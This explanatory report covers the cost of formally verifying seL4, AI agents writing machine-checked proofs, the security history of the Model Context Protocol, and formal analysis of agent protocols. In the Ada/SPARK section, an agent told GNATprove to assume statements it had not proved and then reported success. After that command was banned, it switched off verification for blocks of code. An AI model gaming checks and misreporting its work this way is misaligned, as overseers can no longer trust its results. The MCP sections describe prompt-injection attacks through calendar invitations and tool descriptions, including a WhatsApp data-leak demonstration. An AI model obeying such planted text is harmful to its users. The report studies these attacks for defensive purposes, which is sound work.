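| Local optimisation | Small | Small, roughly in proportion |
| New request that combines existing ones | 1 day | Less than 1 person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
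| Single-use permission to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The reply permission took a lot of work to verify because the kernel had previously created and deleted permissions only under tight restrictions. Now it had to do so while passing a message, and some of the conditions for doing this safely turned out to be false.

Large changes to seL4 are still slow to verify. A newer configuration lets critical real-time tasks share a processor with less important ones, a capability carmakers need. Proving its functional correctness has taken years. By July 2026 the proof was complete for RISC-V processors but still in progress for 64-bit Arm.

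### A free proof with few users

The code and proofs have been open source since 2014, so an organisation that wants seL4 doesn't have to pay for the original proof. Even so, the users and trials in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) are mostly in defence, government and critical infrastructure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with seL4 for ten years. Other projects include satellite software for the US Air Force and a small robot that police and soldiers can throw into a building. ABB has evaluated seL4 for control systems in energy and transport, and the carmaker NIO presented its vehicle operating system. According to one abstract, more than 275 million cars have QNX, BlackBerry's microkernel, so seL4 seems to have won little of a large market.

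A kernel is only a small part of a product. Companies have decades of software written for other systems, and seL4's proof does not cover it. A project for a satellite platform lets an old program run whole inside a virtual machine on seL4, so engineers can move its parts out one at a time. Otherwise, a company would have to rewrite a lot of software before it could launch anything.

The summit's organisers also describe a deadlock. Companies won't invest in the tools and training without a market, the market won't grow unless authorities require formal verification, and authorities won't require it until the tools and training are mature. This resembles the bootstrapping problem that held back secure internet protocols.

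Certification rules could put a verified product at a disadvantage. June Andronick, who heads both the seL4 Foundation and a company that sells verification, found no mention of formal verification in the draft operating-system standard for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A maker with a proof would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors. The drafters accepted three additions from her, though the standard was not yet final. These should help seL4 compete by giving credit for a proof, but they don't require every maker to have one.

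### An author that nobody has to trust

AI agents can take over much of the proof work because a separate program checks the result. A typical loop works like this:

1. A person gives the agent a standard, or a description of what the software must do.
2. The agent writes the code and its contracts, which set out what must be true before and after each function runs.
3. A verification tool turns these into proof obligations, small logical statements that must all be true.
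4. A solver proves each obligation or reports that it could not, often with a counterexample.
5. The agent works out whether the cause is a bug, a missing condition or a limit of the solver. It makes a change and runs the tool again.

Suppose a list has ten entries, numbered 0 to 9, and a function reads entry i + 1. The tool has to prove that i + 1 is at most 9, and the solver reports that this fails when i = 9. If the agent adds a contract requiring i to be at most 8, the function passes, but the tool then has to prove that every call to the function keeps i within that limit.

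Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Finding a proof may take thousands of attempts, and the failed ones use time and money but do no harm. Checking a proof is mechanical, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote it.

This argument covers only the proof, not the specification, which the agent must not be able to change unnoticed. The amount of software people have to trust also varies by tool. Isabelle relies on its small core, whereas many tools for ordinary code depend on large solvers.

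### The Ada/SPARK experiment

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how Tobias Philipp of secunet used this loop to build a collection of security software. The agents wrote in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language suited to formal analysis, and the tool GNATprove checked the code. Philipp began with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and switched to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money. The supervisor chose between options and reviewed the specifications, but wrote no code or proofs. The one exception was a hash map module, whose code and contracts a person had already written.

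The collection has 77,700 lines of code, and GNATprove discharged all 49,280 proof obligations. It includes TLS 1.3, a prototype of SSH, a secure chat client and several encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers.

The agents proved functional correctness for the simplest mathematics, such as hash functions, AES encryption and one key-exchange calculation. For the post-quantum methods and all the communication protocols, they proved only the absence of run-time errors, meaning that the code never reads outside an array, overflows a number or uses data before setting it. Such a proof would have ruled out Heartbleed, but it doesn't show that a function returns the right answer or that a protocol keeps secrets.

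Three modules, ML-KEM, FrodoKEM (another post-quantum method) and the SSH prototype, took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. A junior SPARK developer had needed six weeks, about 240 hours, for a comparable FrodoKEM, while the agents' version needed about six hours of supervision. That cut the human time by a factor of 40, or about 20 after Philipp allowed for review and for writing the agents' instructions, though the estimate is based on this one comparison.

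### What the prover let through

FrodoKEM's encoder packs the bits of a message into a grid of numbers. The agent always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version. The code passed every proof obligation because it had no run-time errors, and it also passed the official test cases for the smallest version. The error appeared only when the test cases for the larger versions failed.

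In SSH, both sides make their keys by hashing the same values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of those values. GNATprove accepted the code. The handshake also seemed to work, because that stage doesn't use the new keys. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation. If the agent had tested its client only against a server with the same mistake, their keys would have matched.

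As with Balancer, nobody had specified the property that the code broke. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish specifications in a form that a prover can read, so that errors like these would make a proof fail, though he doesn't think this would solve everything. The prover also couldn't be used to check whether an operation's timing leaked a secret, so he tested for that separately.

More worryingly, one agent cheated in the first attempt at ML-KEM. When it couldn't prove some obligations, it used a command that makes GNATprove assume a statement without proof, then reported success. Philipp banned the command, but the agent began switching off verification for blocks of code instead. He couldn't ban that setting outright because it has legitimate uses, such as for code that handles network connections, so he relied on human review. Reviewers therefore have to check what the agent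 left out of the proof as well as what it proved.

### 180 million lines of proof

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. That is 900 times the length of seL4's proof.

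The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of the project's tests finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes and apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

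The work reached this scale largely because of the property chosen. "Does not crash" means the same for every library, so nobody had to specify what each one should do. An image library could pass even if it turned every photograph into a black rectangle. Both companies also benefit commercially if people believe AI makes verification affordable, though machine-checked proofs are easier to test than most company claims.

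Mathematics offers an even clearer example of AI quickly producing a proof from a short specification. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. The seL4 team averaged 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the verified C compiler CompCert took 3 person-years and 42,000 lines, a similar rate. At the seL4 rate, 13 million lines would take 1,300 person-years, though people writing by hand would have more reason to keep the proof short.

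### Cost per line

The figures below assume 1,800 working hours in a person-year. Philipp doesn't give separate line counts for ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, so his three modules total between 3,800 lines, the size of SSH alone, and 36,900, which includes his whole encryption library.

| Work | What it establishes | Total cost | Cost per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL6 certification of seL4 (rule of thumb) | Evaluation without a full proof of the code | $87 million | $10,000 |
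| seL4 proof | Functional correctness | 20 person-years, or about $6 million | About 4 hours, or $690 |
| Repeat of the seL4 proof (estimate) | Functional correctness | 6 person-years | About 1.2 hours |
| Three SPARK modules by AI agents | Absence of run-time errors | 16 hours of supervision and €150 | 2 to 15 seconds, and up to 4 cents |

By this measure the agents needed between 1,000 and 10,000 times less human work per line than the seL4 team. Philipp's comparison of two versions of the same software shows a reduction of only 20 to 40 times, so most of the difference must come from something other than AI. The seL4 team proved a much stronger property about code whose parts depend heavily on one another, and had to build many of its tools first. The SPARK figure includes writing the code as well as proving it, but leaves out much of the preparation. A full run of the prover also takes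 hours. The 20 to 40 times figure is the better guide to how much human work AI saves on a given job, even though it comes from a single module.

### Will cheap proof make verification ordinary?

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software solely to the need to write proofs by hand. If that is right, verification should now spread quickly. Kleppmann expects it to become mainstream, partly because people can't review all the code that AI produces and would be better off asking for a proof. The project behind the Lean proof assistant quotes Son Ho, who works on the encryption library SymCrypt at Microsoft, as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it" (Lean, 2026).

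Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the difficulty has moved to specifications and models. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells expertise in both, but their examples are good. In one, an AI tool had to translate a deliberately false step into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The tool declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

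One agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5 percent of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5 percent. In tests on real systems, AI-written TLA+ models scored almost 100 percent for syntax and about 46 percent for matching the code. Newer models will probably do better, but they still lack an automatic check that rejects a wrong specification as reliably as Lean rejects a wrong proof.

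The abstract specification of seL4 took about 4 person-months to write, and the proof took 11 person-years, so an agent that could write the proof would remove most of the effort. But the first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of these changes concerned bugs, so the experts working on the proof were also finding errors in the specification. If agents do that work, somebody still has to decide whether each change they propose is a correction or a way to make the proof easier.

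Some jobs avoid much of this. When a programmer translates code into another language or makes it faster, the specification can simply be that it behaves as before. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a system that generates such specifications automatically. Data compression has a similarly short rule, that compressing a file and then decompressing it must return the original (Lorica, 2026, *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*). Even this rule is incomplete, since a program that never makes files smaller also satisfies it. Bugs can also lie in software that the proof does not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified compression program exposed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs.

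Maintaining proofs should also take less work. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, calls maintenance one of the biggest burdens of formal proof and finds that AI agents ease it greatly. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes an AI system that proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. The unproved theorems probably include many of the hardest. *Vero* (2026) cautions that easy properties can inflate a partial score like this, and that when an agent has also written the code, a missing proof may mean the code is wrong.

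Demand is harder to predict. seL4's users have had its proof for free since 2014, yet it is still a specialist product, so the price of proof can't be the only thing holding it back. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* warns that organisations may not adopt verified code even when it exists. AI could weaken this barrier by making old software cheaper to move, and attacks by AI could make buyers care more about security. But companies can also use the same agents to find and fix bugs without finishing a proof, and many may decide that this is enough. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Claude, asked to formalise one of Anthropic's own software kits, produced 16 fixes from a couple of short prompts.

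## The Model Context Protocol: security rules added after adoption

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used way for AI agents to reach files, databases and other programs. Anthropic released it in November 2024 with no rules on how servers should check who is using them. Each of the four later versions has added such rules, but developers were already building thousands of servers, and authorization is still optional.

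### One tool call

The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools, for example for searching a calendar. The host runs a separate client for each server, and the client handles the messages between them. Suppose Alice asks her assistant whether she is free on Friday:

1. The client asks the calendar server what tools it has. The server returns a name, a description and an input format for each.
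2. The host gives the language model Alice's question together with these descriptions.
3. The model writes a request to call the search tool with Friday's date.
4. The client sends the request to the server as a short structured message.
5. The server searches the calendar and returns the result as text.
6. The host adds the result to the model's input, and the model answers Alice or calls another tool.

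A server can be local or remote. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees MCP, explains that a host starts a local server as another program on the same computer and exchanges text with it directly. The client reaches a remote server over HTTP.

The shared format saves developers a lot of work. Without it, they might have to write 1,000 separate connections to link each of ten applications to 100 services. With MCP, they write ten clients and 100 servers.

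### Planted text and stolen tokens

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, and nothing reliably separates the two. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. For example, an attacker could send Alice an invitation with instructions in its description to forward her appointments to a stranger. The text reaches the model in step 5, and if the assistant also has an email tool, it may follow them. Whoever runs the server writes the tool descriptions, so they can plant instructions there too.

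OAuth, an older web standard, deals with a different problem. It lets Alice give a program limited access to an account without telling it her password:

1. The client contacts the calendar server, which refuses the request and names an authorization server, the service that handles logins.
2. The client opens that service in Alice's browser. She logs in and approves, say, read-only access.
3. The authorization server sends the client a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token.
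4. The client includes the token in every later request.

Anyone who obtains the token can normally use it until it expires. OAuth can keep strangers out of Alice's calendar, but the calendar server accepts a valid token whether her assistant is acting on her question or on a planted sentence. Narrow permissions still limit the damage, since an assistant with read-only access can't delete anything.

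### Half a billion downloads a month

MCP spread quickly. On its first anniversary, the project had 10,000 active servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code for building clients and servers, according to its blog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported the protocol by then, although their makers compete with Anthropic.

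In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million monthly SDK downloads, four times as many as at the start of the year. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reported close to half a billion. These figures overstate the number of developers, because automated systems often download the same code each time they rebuild a program. They also cover different sets of SDKs. The 2025 figure included only Python and TypeScript, according to Anthropic, while the announcement counted all the SDKs in the project's top tier. Even so, these counting issues can't explain all of the growth.

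In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, to keep it independent of any one vendor. The maintainers can change the specification and the official SDKs, but other companies decide when to update their own servers.

### Five versions

| Version | Main change to the security rules | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization rules | |
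| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Improvised logins on every server |
| June 2025 | Tokens requested for one named server | A malicious server reusing a token elsewhere |
| November 2025 | Client metadata documents | Separate registrations with every login service |
| July 2026 | Checks on which login service sent a code | A client passing the code to the wrong service |

The launch specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024) left authentication and authorization out of the core protocol and invited developers to discuss how to add them. In the meantime, clients and servers could agree on their own methods. The overview of the launch version (Model Context Protocol, 2024) listed security principles but said that the protocol "cannot enforce" them, and only recommended that developers build in consent and access controls.

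The March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, released four months after the protocol's launch, added an authorization framework based on OAuth. The framework included protections that many developers would have overlooked. For example, the client must create a secret at the start of a login and present it when exchanging the authorization code for an access token, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it. The same version let servers label tools as read-only or destructive. These labels are useful when the server is honest, but a malicious server can label its tools falsely.

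The June 2025 version dealt with servers that misuse tokens. Suppose Alice connects to a server for train times that belongs to a thief. The server names her employer's authorization server as its own, so she sees a familiar login page and approves. Her client sends the token to the thief, who uses it to open files on her employer's server. According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog, the June 2025 version requires clients to name the server they want a token for. The authorization server can then issue a token for the train server only, and the file server has to reject it. This works only if the client names the server, the authorization server limits the token to it, and the file server checks that limit. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, wrote in September 2026 that developers still widely omitted both the client's request and the server's check.

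The next change concerned how an authorization server learns which application is asking for access. Since March 2025, MCP had recommended that applications register themselves automatically because, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) authorization text, they can't know every server in advance and registering by hand would put users off. But 50 applications and 1,000 authorization servers could produce 50,000 registrations, and each server had to accept registrations from applications it had never seen before.

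With a client metadata document, the application's maker publishes one file at a web address, which serves as the application's ID. The authorization server fetches the file and checks where it may send the code. In this example, 50 files replace 50,000 registrations. WorkOS adds that authorization servers no longer have to handle spam registrations. The document shows who controls a web address, but not whether that person is honest. IETF slides describe the same need among users of WordPress and the social network Mastodon, so the problem was not limited to AI.

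The July 2026 version addressed a risk for clients that use many login services, known as authorization servers. Suppose Alice's client begins a login with a thief's server, which redirects her browser to her employer's server. She logs in there, and the employer's server sends the client a code. The client then sends that code to the thief's server, because it began the login with that server. According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog for July 2026, the client must now check that the server name in the reply, called the issuer, matches the one it recorded at the start. In this example the names differ, so the client stops. The client must also store its credentials for each server separately.

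The check has a gap because the specification recommends, but does not require, that authorization servers include their name in the reply. If the name is missing and the server has not announced that it supplies one, the client proceeds. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later version.

### Why the July version dropped sessions

The biggest change in July, which had little to do with security, was to make each request contain everything a server needs. Previously a client opened a session and received an ID to send with each request. A company with ten machines running the same server had to route a client back to the machine that held its session, or give all ten a shared record of sessions. Now any of the ten can handle the request. The maintainers say this was one of the features developers had requested most, for reliability and scale.

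Removing protocol session IDs means that attackers can no longer steal them, but servers that need to remember something between requests may hand that information to the client and get it back later. The Model Context Protocol's release candidate post (2026) gives the example of a server that asks for confirmation before deleting three files. The server sends the client the question and an encoded list of the files. If it trusts whatever list comes back, a client could return one that includes someone else's files. Developers therefore have to verify the list or make it tamper-proof. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that Akamai, an internet security company, warned of this kind of tampering before the release.

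Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the new version shifts enforcement from the protocol to developers. This claim is fair for information that clients now keep, but less so for logins. Since March 2025, clients that use MCP's authorization have had to send a token with every request, even within a session, so servers that relied on the session alone were already breaking the rules.

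The July version also required at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. This gives developers time to adapt, but it also keeps older methods available, including automatic registration. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the maintainers announced in November a fixed schedule of two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027.

A proposed addition to the standard now can't become final until the project's test suite has a matching test. This change is less noticed than others but may matter more for conformance. The project uses the same suite to grade its official SDKs. The tests check software against the specification, while researchers have also built formal models of MCP that can reveal faults in the specification itself.

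### Mandatory or optional?

SC Media reported that the July version "mandates OAuth 2.1". A comparison by the Agentic AI Foundation also describes OAuth as a requirement, which may explain some of the confusion. The software company Hyrax (2026) dates the mandate earlier, to November 2025. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes authorization as optional.

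The NSA is right that authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The protocol's *Authorization* (2026), released in July, states that "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations", as did the first authorization rules in March 2025. It says that developers who support authorization over HTTP SHOULD follow MCP's version, and the strict requirements apply only to those who choose to do so.

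A remote server can conform to MCP without requiring a login, whether it gives weather forecasts to anyone or exposes a company's customer records. A server that adopts MCP's authorization rules but accepts tokens meant for other servers does not conform. Local servers SHOULD NOT follow these rules, and instead take any passwords or keys from the computer's own settings.

The introduction to the protocol's authorization rules makes authorization optional, so the requirements that follow apply only to implementations that support it. A reader who starts at the list of requirements can easily miss this condition and see only that authorization servers MUST implement OAuth 2.1 and that MCP servers MUST check their tokens.

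### Incidents and disclosures

The NSA lists several problems that became known in 2025. Most of its sources are security researchers, and some of the cases were demonstrations rather than thefts. In one demonstration, researchers connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation, then switched after its second use to one that led the assistant to reveal the user's messages.

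In another case, users of GitHub's MCP server gave tools access to all of their code repositories at once, both public and private, so a compromised tool could copy private material into a public repository. Researchers also found a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, that let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

The dispute of April 2026 was about local servers. To start one, a host runs a command from its settings, so an attacker who can change those settings can make the host run a different command. Researchers at OX Security called this a design flaw, while MCP's maintainers considered it intended behaviour. Cross (2026), in *MCP Attack Vectors Enterprises Are Missing, Reports Warn*, describes OX's advisory as one of several that criticised MCP's design for putting functionality before security.

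A host can't start a program without running a command, but it can show the user the command first or accept only commands from an approved list. The two sides disagree about who should be responsible for these safeguards. If each application's developers have to add them, some will forget. The July changelog has no new rule on starting local servers, so the responsibility stays with those developers.

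*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) describes a weakness found by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. A server would accept a web address from an agent and contact it without checking where it led. Anyone who could influence the agent could use the server to reach systems inside the organisation's network. Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and an Indonesian city government all fixed flaws of this type. Mohiuddin also reported unresolved findings in five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims.

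He had predicted in May that teams with no shared code would keep making this mistake, because it came from how people build MCP servers. The five fixes support his prediction, but without a count of the servers he checked, they don't show how common the flaw is. JPMorgan's developers had adapted an AWS program that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, and ended up with one tool that checked addresses against an approved list and another that fetched any address.

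Later that month IBM disclosed critical flaws in Langflow, a program for building AI agents. Trent (2026) explains in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that Langflow's default settings gave any visitor an administrator's session. An earlier fix had shortened the session but still gave it to anyone who asked.

| Disclosure | Main cause | Would MCP's authorization rules help? |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2025 | Misleading tool description | No, the assistant already had valid access |
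| GitHub, 2025 | Permissions too broad | Partly, if users grant less access |
| MCP Inspector, 2025 | Flaw in a testing program | No |
| Local commands, April 2026 | Host runs whatever its settings contain | No, the rules exclude local servers |
| Web addresses, October 2026 | Server doesn't check where an address leads | Partly, by limiting who can use the server |
| Langflow, October 2026 | Unsafe default login | Only if developers replace the default |

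The maintainers explain the main changes by citing kinds of attack and developers' requests, not particular incidents. The June 2025 rule was meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens, but it would not have stopped the WhatsApp demonstration, where the malicious server never needed one. The maintainers describe the issuer check as a defence that takes little effort against an attack that is more likely when one client uses many servers. Metadata documents addressed a problem of scale and had some security benefits, and the maintainers removed sessions mostly for reasons of scale. The incidents may still have influenced the maintainers, but MCP's history doesn't fit the simple pattern of TLS before version 1.3, where patches followed specific attacks.

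### Pressure from outside

The NSA's guidance of May 2026 is the most detailed official criticism of MCP. The agency compares MCP to early web protocols and finds that adoption has outpaced security. It objects that authorization is optional, that MCP neither requires tokens to expire nor defines how to cancel them, and that a server can often change what it does after the user has approved it. It concludes that security depends on the care of individual developers "rather than protocol guarantees".

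The NSA tells organisations to add their own protections by isolating tools from the rest of the computer, recording every tool call, signing sensitive messages and scanning their networks for unapproved servers. It also recommends blocking servers' access to internal networks they don't need, which would have limited the damage from the flaws Mohiuddin reported.

This guidance probably had little effect on the July version. The maintainers had published their plan for removing sessions in December 2025, and they closed the release candidate to new features on 21 May, the same month the guidance appeared. The guidance could affect the next version more.

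OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, has also produced an MCP Top 10. Its first entry is the mishandling of tokens and other secrets, such as passwords that developers write into their code. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) cites a comparison with the NSA guidance in which only two of the ten categories concern text that an agent reads. The other eight concern matters such as credentials and permissions, which security teams have dealt with for years. This suggests that familiar methods could fix many of the problems with MCP servers, though counting categories doesn't show which ones cause the most harm.

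Dhamsania also reports a test, attributed to Palo Alto Networks, in which attacks succeeded 78.3 percent of the time against an agent connected to five servers. The rate would depend heavily on the model and the attacks, but each new server adds text that the agent will read. Microsoft recommends a gateway in front of all of a company's servers. The gateway can refuse requests without a valid token, as browsers can refuse an insecure site. It can also raise an alarm if a tool's description changes, which could catch the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. The NSA suggests similar traffic inspection but warns that the available products are still immature.

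NIST is also working on AI agents. Advice from either agency can influence what buyers ask for, but it can't force a private company to require a login on its server.

### How many servers check who is calling?

The best available figure is that 8.5 percent of MCP servers use OAuth. It comes from a survey by the security company Astrix, which Hyrax quotes from Microsoft. The figure doesn't establish Hyrax's conclusion that most servers broke the rules, because authorization is optional and the specification tells developers not to use its authorization rules for local servers. A server without OAuth may also restrict access with another credential, such as a fixed key, though fixed keys are usually riskier because they tend to last longer and allow more.

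The NSA writes that many implementations have no authentication at all, but it doesn't give a percentage. Old versions of the protocol also stay in use. Stack Overflow (2026) wrote in January that the June 2025 version was more widely implemented than the November 2025 version. The four main SDKs supported the July 2026 version on the day it came out, but a server doesn't get the new rules until its developer updates it.

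Published counts of exposed servers range from under 2,000 to 200,000. Such counts can differ a hundredfold and all be accurate, because they can measure different things. Suppose a company has 100 MCP servers. Eighty run on employees' laptops, 15 run on its internal network and five are on the public internet. Two of those five require no login. A scan of the internet would find five servers, or two if the researchers count only those that require no login. An estimate based on the number of copies of a vulnerable program could be 100.

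Scans miss servers at unusual addresses and can include deliberately public services that have nothing to protect. Estimates from downloads include copies that nobody runs. Any count also depends on its date, since downloads can quadruple within a year. The most useful figure for judging the risk of unauthorized access would be the number of reachable servers that offer private data without a login, but researchers would have to examine what each server contains to find it.

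### Was it reasonable to launch without authorization?

According to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, people at first mostly ran MCP servers on their own computers. A program that a user starts on their laptop can usually read their files already, so an OAuth login between it and their assistant would have added little protection. It would also have made the protocol harder to try, and in Thaler and Aboba's case studies, ease of adoption mattered more at first than security. If MCP had started with today's authorization rules, developers might have chosen a simpler protocol that was harder to fix.

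The maintainers also moved quickly compared with earlier cases. They published OAuth rules within four months of launch, whereas Britain's binding ban on shared passwords in devices came seven and a half years after the attack on Dyn. The maintainers had told developers at launch that authorization was missing, and because the protocol used dated versions, they could add it in a later one.

MCP was never only for programs on one computer, which weakens this defence. The launch version supported remote connections over HTTP, so developers could put a server on the internet but had no common way to protect it. Some of those early servers are probably still running, and their owners may not know that the rules have changed.

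Keeping authorization optional for every remote server is harder to justify two years later, when banks and government agencies use MCP. If the maintainers required authorization, they would still have to make exceptions, because a public weather server doesn't need to identify its users.

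## Formal analysis of AI agent protocols

In December 2025, *Systematization of Knowledge*, a review of MCP's security, called formal verification of the protocol "largely open". By September 2026, researchers had published at least four studies applying formal methods to MCP or related protocols. They found some faulty code, but mostly missing rules.

### Agents that hand work to other agents

MCP connects an agent to tools, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects it to other agents, which may belong to other companies. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation. More than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), and Huawei uses it between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps. The first stable version, 1.0, came out on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide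 Part 1*. In August the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation.

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to book a hotel. The assistant reads a booking agent's card, a published file that lists the agent's skills, address and login method. It logs in, sends a task and receives updates until the task ends. The booking agent may pause to ask for more information or credentials, and it may pass part of the job to a third agent. Alice's assistant can't see how the other agents do the work. This lets companies cooperate without exposing their internal systems, but it also stops the assistant from checking what happens to Alice's data.

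The broadest of the four studies, *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), covers MCP, A2A and three other protocols:

- The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) lets agents identify one another across the internet with verifiable digital identities.
- The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) came from IBM and carried messages between agents. It merged into A2A in August 2025.
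- The Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to coding agents, and lets those agents read and write files.

### From a sentence to a failed test

Zheng and colleagues built a system called AgentThread, which works in five steps:

1. People collect a protocol's specification, data formats, documentation and example code.
2. Software helps them extract each clause that affects security. It links the clause to its source and labels it MUST, SHOULD or MAY. If the text has no clause on a point, the label records that too.
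3. The clauses become structured records of who acts, under what conditions, and what changes. An ambiguous clause keeps all its possible meanings.
4. A compiler turns the records into a TLA+ model. A model checker then tests each security property separately, so that one failure doesn't hide another.
5. Adapter code replays each counterexample on a real SDK. Sometimes there is nothing to run, for instance because the SDK has no function for cancelling a credential. The researchers then confirm from the source code that it is missing.

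The attacker in these models has the powers that Dolev and Yao described, and can also plant instructions in a tool's results, exaggerate an agent's abilities and pass on permissions improperly. The models keep the attacker's actions separate from ordinary ones, so a reader can see whether a failure requires an attacker. In one MCP failure that required no attacker, a session's credential stayed valid after the session closed.

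### Read access that turns into write access

Delegation shows the method at its clearest. Agent A may read and write a set of files. It grants agent B reading only, and B then passes writing on to agent C. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, an earlier paper by two members of the team, give the invariant that forbids this. For any two different agents x and y:

delegation[x][y] ⊆ original_caps[x]

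The left side is the set of permissions that x has passed to y, the right side is the set that x was entitled to, and ⊆ means "is contained in".

| Step | Permissions passed on | Permissions the sender was entitled to | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grants B reading | {read} | {read, write} | Holds |
| B grants C writing | {write} | {read} | Broken |

A2A does not limit how much authority an agent may pass on, so the model allows the second step, and the model checker returns it as a counterexample.

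The invariant also depends on how precisely the model describes each permission. Suppose B can already write to some files of its own. If the model records this only as "write", B can pass "write" to C without breaking the invariant, even though A never granted that permission for this task. A safer specification would also name the files and the task.

B can't be trusted to check that the rule is followed, so C, or the service that holds the files, needs evidence of what A originally allowed. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built such a check for a simulated medical claim. A patient's agent authorizes a payment, a hospital's agent adds its part, and an insurer's agent decides the claim. A record of the original authorization travels with the request.

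The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks. In the remaining case, the researchers changed the hospital's grant to include permission to approve the payment. The code that checks the chain of delegation accepted the change because it only confirmed that the right agents appeared in the right order and did not compare their permissions. This test covered one component. In a complete request, an outsider could not have made the change without the system's secret key.

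The hospital's agent had that key because every agent that verified the record used the same one. In a separate experiment, it raised the payment limit from €120 to €9,000 and recomputed the record's checksum, and the altered record passed every check. If the patient's agent signed the authorization with its own private key, the other agents could verify the limit but not change it. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the full set of checks took a median of about 5 milliseconds, excluding network time.

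### Broken rules and missing rules

AgentThread has 11 security checks and five protocols, which makes 55 combinations. Zheng and colleagues report 35 specification-level findings. The counts below come from their full results.

| Protocol | Failed | Passed | Not applicable or not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| A2A | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| ANP | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| ACP | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 1 | 4 |
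| Total | 35 | 10 | 10 |

Zheng and colleagues call a failed check a violation only when a MUST clause requires the property, because only MUST is binding. They describe other failures as weak recommendations or gaps in the design. A2A's failures on delegation, user consent, record-keeping and cancelling credentials are gaps in the design. Most of the findings they discuss are of this kind.

A maintainer can fix a reported violation of the standard as a bug, but reporting a missing requirement means asking for a change to the standard, and other companies may have good reasons to object.

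The clearest violation they report concerns MCP, whose specification says that servers MUST sanitize the output of tools. The team sent five texts containing planted instructions through the SDK, and all five came out unchanged. The three official example servers also let every planted instruction through. MCP's maintainers could argue that the clause binds servers and not the SDK, which is a kit for building them, but that argument doesn't cover the example servers.

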